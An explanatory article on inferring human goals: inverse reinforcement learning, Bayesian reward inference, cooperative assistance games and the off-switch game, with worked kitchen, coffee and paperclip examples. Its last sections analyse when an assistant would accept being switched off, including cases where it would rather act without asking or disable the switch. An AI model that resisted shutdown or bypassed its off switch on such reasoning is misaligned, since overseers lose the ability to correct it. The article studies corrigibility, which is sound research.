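# Inferring a person's goals while helping them: assistance games, reward inference and reinforcement learning

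## What it means to infer a reward, and the tools needed to act on it

Reward inference tries to work out what a person wants from what they do. It is used mainly in machines that help people, because a helper is rarely told the full goal and often has to act before it can be sure what the goal is. The subject grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect a numerical reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and a computer searches for good behaviour, whereas reward inference starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

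A cook puts a pan on the stove and starts to chop an onion while a helper stands by. The onion could be the start of a soup, a curry or an omelette. If the helper fetches stock now, it saves the cook a trip to the cupboard if the dish is soup, but gets in the way if it is an omelette. The helper could wait to see the next ingredient, but by then the cook may have made the trip. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) uses cooking as one of its examples. The human picks a dish from a finite set, and the assistant sees the room and every move the human makes, but never the choice of dish.

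### The kitchen as a decision problem

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states the world can be in (onion whole or chopped, stock in the cupboard or on the counter) and the actions available. It also gives transition probabilities, the chance of each next state after each action. For example, reaching for the top shelf usually brings down the stock and occasionally breaks a jar. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action.

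The remaining part is a reward function, a rule that scores each state and action. For a cook who wants soup, finished soup might score 10, each minute of work −1 and finished curry 0. A cook who wants curry has a different reward function, even in the same kitchen. Researchers write θ for the reward parameters, the unknown quantity that determines which reward function the human has. In this example, θ is the dish the cook wants.

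A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Its value is the total reward it can expect to collect from a starting state s₀:

V(s₀) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. A step can therefore be good or bad before any reward arrives. Fetching the stock brings no reward in itself, but its Q is high if the dish is soup.

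Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with high total reward. In a small MDP with known transition probabilities, a computer can find the best policy exactly by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. In larger problems it has to learn by trial and error.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2017, is a common algorithm for the trial-and-error case. PPO runs the policy, usually a neural network, for a while and estimates whether each action led to a better result than the policy normally gets from that state. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. A lucky run could change the policy a lot on little evidence, so PPO removes the gain from changing an action's probability by a large amount in a single update. It then collects new experience with the updated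 policy and repeats.

All of this applies to the cook, who knows the dish. The helper doesn't know it, so it faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision maker cannot see part of the state and keeps a belief about it. In assistance problems, this belief is a probability distribution over θ given everything the assistant has seen. It might be 50% soup, 30% curry and 20% omelette. Seeing an onion barely changes these probabilities, but seeing a tin of coconut milk shifts most of the probability to curry.

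Fern and colleagues call their special case a hidden-goal MDP. The goal stays fixed throughout the episode, the two parties take turns, the assistant may pass, and all rewards are counted from the human's side. A good assistant needs more than the current state of the counter, because earlier moves are evidence about the dish. Its belief about the goal can replace that history. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when both parties work to maximize the human's reward, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief.

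### Rewards that would explain what a person did

The oldest way to form a belief about a person's reward function is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring the function from behaviour that the researcher assumes to be optimal or nearly so. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) makes the strict assumption that the observed person always picks a best action, and describes the set of all reward functions under which that would be true.

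For a finite MDP the description is a list of inequalities, which Jordan Alexander's 2018 article for The Gradient, *Learning from humans*, sets out. Label the person's chosen action in each state a₁. The person's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

R lists the reward for each state, P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities under actions a₁ and a, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP₁)⁻¹ turns immediate rewards into long-run values. The inequality requires that, from every state, action a₁ leads to states that are at least as valuable on average as those action a leads to.

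Unfortunately, R = 0 passes this test. If nothing matters, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Many less trivial reward functions pass too, and Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue for all their algorithms. To choose among these functions, they looked for rewards that separate the observed action from the next best one by as much as possible, and they added a penalty that keeps the rewards small and mostly zero. The result is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) extends this formulation. But the selection rule is a heuristic, because nothing in the person's behaviour favours the reward with the widest gap.

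Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert without recovering the expert's true reward. Their example was driving, where a person trades off speed, distance to other cars, a preference for the middle lane and other features, but could not write down the exact weights. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features like these, R(s) = w · φ(s), with w unknown. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ is the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates over time. If the learner's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's, its value is also within ε of the expert's, whatever the true weights are, as long as the vector w has length at most 1.

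Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds, but stated that it may never recover the expert's reward. This hardly matters for a machine that will drive in the expert's place. It matters more for an assistant, which works beside the person, often with different abilities, because the guarantee covers only the decision problem in which the expert gave the demonstrations.

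### Allowing for mistakes

People take wrong turnings, and under the strict assumption a single wrong turning can rule out the true reward. The usual repair is to treat the human as Boltzmann-rational: the human chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In symbols,

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)),

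where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to the human. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the human picks the better action. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note, the choice becomes uniformly random as β approaches 0, and as β grows without limit the human picks only among the best actions, with equal chances if several tie.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this formula inside Bayes' rule. They infer a probability for each reward function instead of choosing just one, because several can explain the same behaviour. In one of their examples, the person keeps returning to a state from which the next move leads to any of three places, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The behaviour would look the same whichever place held the reward. Their method starts with a prior probability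 for each reward function, multiplies it by the probability of every observed action under that function, and rescales the results. In this framework, when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the single most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero.

A small example shows the arithmetic. A human wants coffee or tea, at even odds. The coffee is to the left and the tea to the right. If the goal is coffee, a step left is worth 2 and a step right 0; if the goal is tea, the values are reversed. Set β = 1. The human then steps left with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 when the goal is coffee, and 1/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.12 when it is tea. The assistant sees one step left. Bayes' rule gives

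P(coffee | left) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.88.

Each further step left multiplies the odds on coffee by e² ≈ 7.4, if the values stay the same. After two steps the odds are about 55 to 1 and the probability is 0.98. One step left and one step right cancel out.

The human's movements are the same whatever β the assistant assumes, but the conclusion is not:

| Assumed β | Belief in coffee after one step left | After two steps left |
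|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

Overestimating β can make the assistant overconfident. Suppose the human is distracted and has β = 0.1, but the assistant assumes β = 3. After one step, the assistant is 99.8% sure of the goal, but it is wrong 45% of the time.

A high β does not always make behaviour informative either. If the human begins by filling the kettle, and both drinks need hot water, the belief does not change, however rational the human is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac worked out the general limit. Suppose one goal has a single best action, and a rival goal has two equally good actions, one of which is the same. A perfectly rational human always takes the shared action under the first goal and takes it half the time under the second. Seeing that action raises a belief b in the first goal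 to at most 2b/(1 + b), so 0.25 becomes 0.40. In their block-building task, which has two possible shapes, a robot that starts with a belief of less than one third in the true shape completes the wrong one, and no move by the human can prevent it.

The probabilities the formula gives also depend on what counts as a choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B. One splits off at once, while the other two share a first stretch and divide later. Applying the formula at each junction gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, purely because of where the roads fork, whereas applying it to complete routes gives each a third.

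They compared the two models on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the path model's most likely route overlapped with 78.8% of the distance actually driven, against 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The path model's advantage over the action model is small. Most of its gain over the fastest-route model came from learning the drivers' preferences, which the action model also does.

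People's judgements are also evidence about their reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard step in training chatbots, people judge a model's outputs, typically by saying which of two they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give preferred outputs higher scores, and then optimise the chatbot's policy against those scores, often with PPO. Comparisons are popular because, according to lecture slides from Stanford, they are easier to give than ratings of how good something is. Developers usually fit the reward model with the same Boltzmann formula, treating the two outputs as the available actions.

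### Acting before the answer is in

Once the assistant has a belief about the person's reward function, it still has to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that if no more evidence will arrive, the best policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward function under that belief. This is because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, so planning for the average reward function gives the same result as planning for the whole distribution.

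An assistant usually does get more evidence, which changes the calculation. In the earlier example, the human has taken one step left, β = 1, and the assistant's belief in coffee is 0.88. If fetching the right drink gains 3 and fetching the wrong one loses 5, fetching coffee now is worth 3 × 0.88 − 5 × 0.12 ≈ 2.05 on average, compared with 0 for doing nothing. But the assistant could watch one more step. With probability 0.79, the human goes left again, the belief rises to 0.98, and fetching coffee is worth 2.86. Otherwise, the belief falls back to 0.5, fetching either drink would lose 1 on average, and the assistant does nothing. Watching first is therefore worth about 0.79 × 2.86 ≈ 2.26, so it is better than acting now if the loss from the delay is less than 0.21. An assistant that assumed β = 0.1 would have a belief of only 0.55 after the first step, so it would calculate a negative expected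 value for fetching coffee immediately.

Regret measures the reward lost to such uncertainty, compared with a stated ideal, here an assistant that knows the goal from the start. That assistant would gain 3, so the one that watches first has an expected regret of about 0.74, leaving aside the delay. Fern and colleagues studied a simplified setting in which the assistant offers a helpful action at each step. The human takes it, for a bonus of 1, if it suits the goal, and otherwise ignores it without penalty. A short-sighted rule does well in this setting, with regret no greater than the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the outset. With eight equally likely dishes, the assistant misses at most three bonuses on average. The reason is easiest to see when each dish dictates the cook's next move. The assistant offers the most probable move, so if the cook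 makes a different one, that move had a probability of at most a half. The dishes consistent with that move therefore held at most half of the probability beforehand.

Without such simplifications the problem is much harder. Fern and colleagues proved that planning for a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, meaning it has no known efficient solution, even when the outcomes of the assistant's own actions are certain. Their proof relies on a human whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. A typical cook reveals more, but designers still tend to settle for approximations. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses one called QMDP, in which the assistant picks the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals it considers possible, as if it would know the true goal after the next step.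 Planning this way takes little computation, but it gives the assistant no reason to take an action whose only use is to gain information, such as asking a question.

Researchers went on to study what behaviour can reveal about a reward and how an assistant should act while still uncertain about it. Both questions were easy to answer in the coffee example because the two possible goals, the worth of each step and the human's β were all given. Later proofs showed that behaviour alone is not enough to infer all of these. The example also assumed that the human walks towards the drink without considering that the assistant is watching. Someone who knows that an assistant is trying to guess their goal might instead choose a step that makes the guess easier.

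## 2016: human and assistant as players sharing one reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their 2016 paper around that possibility. They treated the human and the assistant as two players in a game where both receive the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though later papers mostly call it an assistance game. They began by asking what would go wrong if an assistant simply ran IRL on the person it serves and acted on the result.

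### Two faults in plain inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can infer from people's behaviour that they want coffee, but a machine that adopts the inferred reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself. Adopting the person's reward function does no harm when a machine takes over the driving, but an assistant should get the coffee for the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore gave the assistant one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and had it treat the human's behaviour as evidence of what that reward is. The next year they applied the same idea to the question of when an assistant will let itself be switched off.

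The other fault, which is harder to repair, comes from assuming that the person acts efficiently. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while an assistant watches shows it one way of making one cup. They don't show it where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hot plate, because neither matters that morning. A person who wanted the assistant to learn would show it both. The assistant could also ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a cup and get it wrong. Standard IRL allows none of this, because the human acts as if alone and the assistant only watches.

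Fern and colleagues had already let the assistant act during the task. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit both papers with introducing assistance games under different names. The two papers differ in how they treat the human. In a hidden-goal MDP, the human's policy is a fixed part of the model, as the transition probabilities are. This policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and it need not be good. For the assistant, the model amounts to one ordinary MDP per goal, all with the same states, and the assistant must act without knowing which MDP it is in.

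In practice the assistant isn't given the human's policy, so Fern and colleagues estimated it from observation, starting from a prior that favours policies close to optimal. They tested the approach with human subjects in two game-like computer tasks, and on a tool that predicts which folder a computer user is looking for and offers shortcuts to it. In all three cases the assistant substantially reduced the user's effort. But the cook in such a model chops the onion with the same probability whatever the helper will infer from it. The cook is part of the environment and has no reason to teach the helper.

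### The definition of the game

An assistance game has eight components:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world, visible to both players | what is chopped, cooked or still in the cupboard |
| Aᴴ | the human's actions | chop, stir, wait |
| Aᴿ | the assistant's actions, which may be different ones | fetch, wash up, wait |
| T | probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | the chance that reaching for the stock breaks a jar |
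| Θ | possible reward parameters θ, visible only to the human | the dishes the cook might want |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward, the same for both players | 10 for the right dish, −1 per minute |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | probability of each starting state and θ, known to both | how often this cook makes soup |
| γ | discount factor | how much a late dinner loses in value |

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. The human sees θ, which stays fixed. At each step, both players see the state and choose their actions. They then see each other's actions and receive the same reward, and the world moves to a new state. The assistant never sees the reward as a number, because that would give away information about θ, so it has to learn from the human's actions. Some versions change the timing. For example, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human move first at each step so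 that the assistant can respond immediately.

The human's policy πᴴ may depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, and the assistant's policy πᴿ only on what has happened so far. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ)],

where the average runs over the possible values of θ as well as over chance events in the world.

The formula includes no separate reward for teaching or learning. A human who gives up some reward now to inform the assistant can recover it only through the assistant's later actions, so the human teaches just enough to maximize the total reward. The game therefore differs from optimal teaching problems, where fast learning is itself the goal. It also differs from the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer must design pay for an employee with their own goals. The two players here have no conflict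 of interest and differ only in that the human knows θ and the assistant doesn't.

The prior P₀ is an odd part of the definition. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wondered why a person who simply has a goal should know a probability distribution over it, and suggested reading P₀ as the assistant's own prior belief. This reading is more natural, but the assumption is no weaker, because the human still has to know what the assistant believed beforehand to judge how it will interpret a given action.

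### One planner for two players

Finding the best pair of policies means planning for two parties who know different things, which is extremely hard in general. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013; work first presented in 2000) proved that planning for a team whose members each see only part of the situation is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with just two members. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, and any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Exact methods for a POMDP with a single decision maker need only exponential time. If n is 5, then 2ⁿ is 32, but 2 to the power 2ⁿ is over 4 billion. Planning for a team is harder because each member may have to keep track of what the others believe, including what they believe about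 that member.

Assistance games avoid most of this because there is only one secret, θ, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploited this with a method from control theory, which *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) describes in general form. The method replaces the players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what all the players can see. The coordinator gives each player a rule for turning its private information into an action.

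In the smallest example from Nayyar and colleagues, two controllers each see a shared bit and a private bit, then answer with one bit. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so a direct search has to compare 256 pairs. A coordinator who has seen the shared bit only has to choose a rule for each controller that maps its private bit to an answer, and there are 16 pairs of such rules. Doing this for both values of the shared bit takes 32 comparisons and gives an equally good result.

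In an assistance game, the assistant has no private information, so its rule is a single action. The human's rule lists one action for each possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The coordinator might tell the human to prepare bread if they want a sandwich and tomatoes if they want soup, and tell the assistant to prepare bread. The coordinator doesn't know θ but sees which ingredient the human picks up, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. In a general team problem, the hidden state would also have to include each member's private observations, which accumulate over time.

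The coordinator can do as well as two separate players. One of the 2016 reviewers thought the original proof of this was either wrong or unclear, but Hadfield-Menell (2021) sets out the argument in both directions in the doctoral dissertation *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. The human can carry out any coordinator's plan by simulating the coordinator and looking up the action it assigns to the true θ. The coordinator can reproduce any human policy by writing down, after each history, what that policy would do for every θ.

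This explains why the assistant's belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it can replace the whole history of play. In any POMDP, the decision maker can act optimally using only its belief about the hidden state. Both players can see s, so that belief reduces to a probability for each θ. All actions are public, so a human who knows the prior and the agreed policies can also work out the assistant's belief at every point. The human can therefore act optimally based only on s, that belief and θ.

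But the coordinator chooses among far more actions than either player does. At every step, it picks one of |Aᴴ| human actions for each of the |Θ| possible reward parameters, and one of |Aᴿ| assistant actions, which gives |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations. In the sandwich-or-soup example, each player can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing, so there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations. With ten recipes there would be about 4.2 million. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem may still be very hard. Malik and colleagues later found a way to remove the factor |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

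### When the human's policy is fixed

The problem becomes much smaller if the assistant takes the human's policy as given. Suppose the cook chooses each ingredient only by the recipe and by what is already on the counter. The designer can then build the cook's behaviour into the transition probabilities. The result is an ordinary POMDP in which the assistant chooses among its own four actions and θ is the only thing it cannot see. The policy that solves this POMDP is the best response to that human. Laidlaw and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Shah and others with showing this equivalence for assistance games in general. Hidden-goal MDPs already have this form, and Fern and colleagues proved that even these can be very hard to solve.

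Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this view to describe each IRL method as a way of maintaining a belief about θ while responding to a human who is assumed to behave in a particular way. Ng and Russell assume an expert who acts optimally and alone, while the Boltzmann versions allow for occasional mistakes. If the real human behaves as assumed, the assistant should infer θ by IRL and then act on the result.

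The reduction fails if the human takes the assistant's belief into account. Changing the assistant's plan then changes how the human acts, so the designer can't write down the transition probabilities in advance. This leaves open whether a human who expects the assistant to run IRL has any reason to depart from expert behaviour.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answered this with a two-move game. In the learning phase, the human makes office supplies while the assistant watches. In the deployment phase, the assistant makes supplies on its own. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each, while the assistant can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The assistant initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

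An expert in the IRL sense maximises the reward of their own move. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips 2θ and one of each 1, so the expert makes staples when θ is below 0.5 and paperclips when it is above. The expert might make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects such an expert and sees two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It will get no more evidence, so it should plan for the mean, as Ramachandran and Amir showed. At θ = 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the assistant makes 90 staples.

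Suppose the true θ is 0.49, which means the human likes staples very slightly better. The expert's two staples are worth 1.02 and the assistant's 90 staples 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, that move is worth only 1, but the assistant then makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human gives up 0.02 on the first move and gains 4.10 on the assistant's. The assistant wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, but this error is much smaller than acting as if θ were 0.25, and it leads to the right action.

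| Human makes | Assistant concludes | Assistant makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | θ below 0.5, mean 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | θ = 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | θ above 0.5, mean 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

In effect, the human is choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. The first two options are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the last two are equally good when 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values, the human does best to make one of each. An assistant that knows the new thresholds will infer a slightly different mean θ from two staples, about 0.22, but it will still make 90 staples. Neither player can then gain by changing only its own policy.

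The meaning of an action therefore depends on the human's policy. If the human made two staples only when θ was below 1/3, the same two staples would imply a mean of 1/6 for θ.

The example proves that expert behaviour is not always the human's best response to an assistant that runs IRL, but it doesn't show that the loss is usually large. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because the two policies differ for just 11% of the range. Another of the 2016 reviewers asked whether the effect arises only because the two players have different abilities, and in this game it does. If the assistant could also make only two items, making staples throughout would earn 4(1 − θ), which is at least as much as the 2 earned by making one of each whenever θ is 0.5 or less. An expert demonstration would then also be the best way to teach.

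### Demonstrations that teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues next tested a game in which both players have the same abilities. The players navigate a grid in which some areas are worth more than others. In the first half of the game, the human steers a robot, starting from the middle of the map, while the assistant observes. In the second half, the assistant steers the same robot, starting from a random position. The reward at each place is a weighted sum of features, each measuring closeness to a particular point on the map. Both players know where these points are, but only the human knows the weights θ, which range from −1 to 1.

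The assistant used maximum entropy IRL, the path-based method of Ziebart and colleagues. Finding the human's exact best response to it would have taken too much computation, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an approximation. They first calculated φ_θ, the feature totals that the assistant would expect, on average, from a human with reward parameters θ. Then they chose the path τ that maximises

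θ · φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the feature total along the path. The first term is the reward the human collects while demonstrating. The second is a penalty for paths that would mislead the assistant, and η sets how much it counts. With η = 0 the rule produces an ordinary expert demonstration.

On a map with two good areas, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the assistant learns little beyond where the reward is highest. The instructive path visits both areas, and the reward function the assistant infers from it is much closer to the true one. The closer estimate is useful because the assistant may start its own half of the game somewhere else on the map. The two players have the same abilities, but the difference in their situations is enough to make the instructive path worthwhile.

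Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 random sets of reward parameters and tested both kinds of demonstration on each, once with 3 features and once with 10. Regret here is the reward the assistant loses compared with knowing θ. The dissertation gives the averages:

| Measure (lower is better) | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
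| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Distance between true and inferred rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations remove nearly all the regret with 3 features and about three quarters of it with 10, although with 10 the inferred rewards are hardly closer to the true ones than before. The assistant can evidently do well without recovering the whole reward function, as Abbeel and Ng had found for driving.

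These are large effects, but the "human" in both conditions was a program, and the instructive one knew which algorithm the assistant was running. One reviewer asked for experiments with real data. Another asked whether the gap might arise because the human shows only one path. That is plausible, since expert paths from several starting points would probably reveal more of the map, and the experiment did not include them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users of such systems will start to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if they get less reward, but did not test this on people.

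In a follow-up experiment they varied β, which, as in the coffee example, is how rational the assistant assumes the human to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. If β is close to 0, the assistant expects random behaviour whatever θ is, so it learns nothing from the path. If β is very large, the assistant expects only the best path, but many values of θ share the same best path, so the human cannot show the assistant which one is true. With a moderate β, the assistant expects a slightly different mixture of paths for each θ, so the human can signal θ through the choice of path. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot has the same problem when β is very large.

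### Agreeing on a strategy beforehand

The coordinator plans for both players, so the theory assumes that the human and the assistant can settle on a pair of policies before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality", although they thought the results might help to train people to teach better. They left it to future work to explain how two independent parties would arrive at compatible policies.

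The dissertation gives an example of what can go wrong. A human demonstrates a path to a target on a map of grass and dirt. Later, the assistant has to choose between a map with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to like lava or to dislike it just as strongly. The first map has no lava, so this preference doesn't affect which paths are best there, and several are equally good. If the human picks among them at random, the assistant learns nothing about lava and has to guess. Neither player can improve on this alone, because the human gains nothing by choosing a particular path if the assistant ignores the choice, and the assistant gains nothing by paying attention to a random choice.

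If the human and the assistant agree beforehand that one path means "lava is fine" and another means "avoid lava", the assistant always chooses correctly, and the human loses no reward in the demonstration. The opposite code works equally well. But if the human uses one code and the assistant the other, the assistant chooses the wrong map every time, which is worse than guessing.

Players who meet repeatedly may not need the agreement. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate learning algorithm for each player. In the long run, the two players earn at least about 63% of what the best pair of policies would have earned, provided that the human also follows the algorithm.

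## 2017: when an assistant unsure of the goal accepts being switched off

An assistance game gives the assistant a reason to watch the human, and may also give it a reason to let the human switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, even without an instinct for self-preservation, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once the machine is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, asked whether uncertainty about the goal could make an assistant corrigible without a special rule.

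### One action and one switch

The game concerns a single action, such as the kitchen helper pouring cream into the pot. The cook knows the action's value to them, U, while the helper has only a belief about it. The helper moves first and has three options. It can pour at once, leaving the cook no chance to intervene. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the cook to either allow it or switch the helper off.

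| Assistant's choice | Reward if the human would allow the action | Reward if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The assistant's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

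where the averages run over the assistant's belief about U.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, whereas an assistant that decides alone must make the same choice in every case. So Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard value-of-information result, that free information cannot make a decision worse on average because the decision maker can always ignore it. Here the information is whether the human presses the switch.

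Suppose the cream is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Pouring at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the cook stops the helper in the bad cases, so Δ = 6 − 2 = 4. If the cook instead makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the cream is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. This falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4, which is also the probability that the helper is wrong about the cream. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, deferring is better than acting only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the assistant.

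| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human never errs | Δ, if the human never errs | Human error rate above which deference stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that is certain about U is willing to wait only for a perfectly rational human, and even then it gains nothing by waiting. A small penalty for asking would lead it to act without asking.

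The human's choice must also depend on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 1 in the original example, and the helper would do better to disable the switch.

### How much human error is too much

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then let the human make mistakes. They assumed that the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the human is Boltzmann-rational. With β as in the coffee example (their paper uses the letter for its reciprocal), the human allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). They proved that

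Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

C is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess, and |μ| Pr(C) is the average loss this would cause if the human did it at random. The other term accounts for how the human's choice depends on U. The slope π′(U) measures how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and it is multiplied by the assistant's uncertainty σ². For example, with μ = 2 and β = 1, Δ is about 3.0 when σ = 10 but about −0.2 when σ = 1, so consulting the same person is worthwhile only in the first case.

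The paper's example of the second case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain an assistant should be by simulating a designer who builds one for unknown customers, each of whom gives it a noisy signal of what they want. The assistant's work was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty increased Δ but made the work less valuable, especially when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

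The normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula are convenient rather than realistic. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that neither is necessary. The human has only two options, so any mistake means taking the worse one, and the best choice for the assistant depends on just five numbers. These are the probability p that the action is good, the average gain g if it is good, the average loss l if it is bad, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in each case. Acting beats waiting when

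p(1 − r₊)g > (1 − p)r₋l,

provided that acting also beats doing nothing. In words, the good actions the human would wrongly block must be worth more than the harm the human would rightly prevent. A nervous cook who refuses good cream half the time but never accepts bad cream still makes waiting worth 3 in the original example, compared with 2 for pouring at once. The formula covers any belief and any pattern of error, but the assistant has to get the five numbers from somewhere.

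### Obeying people who give imperfect orders

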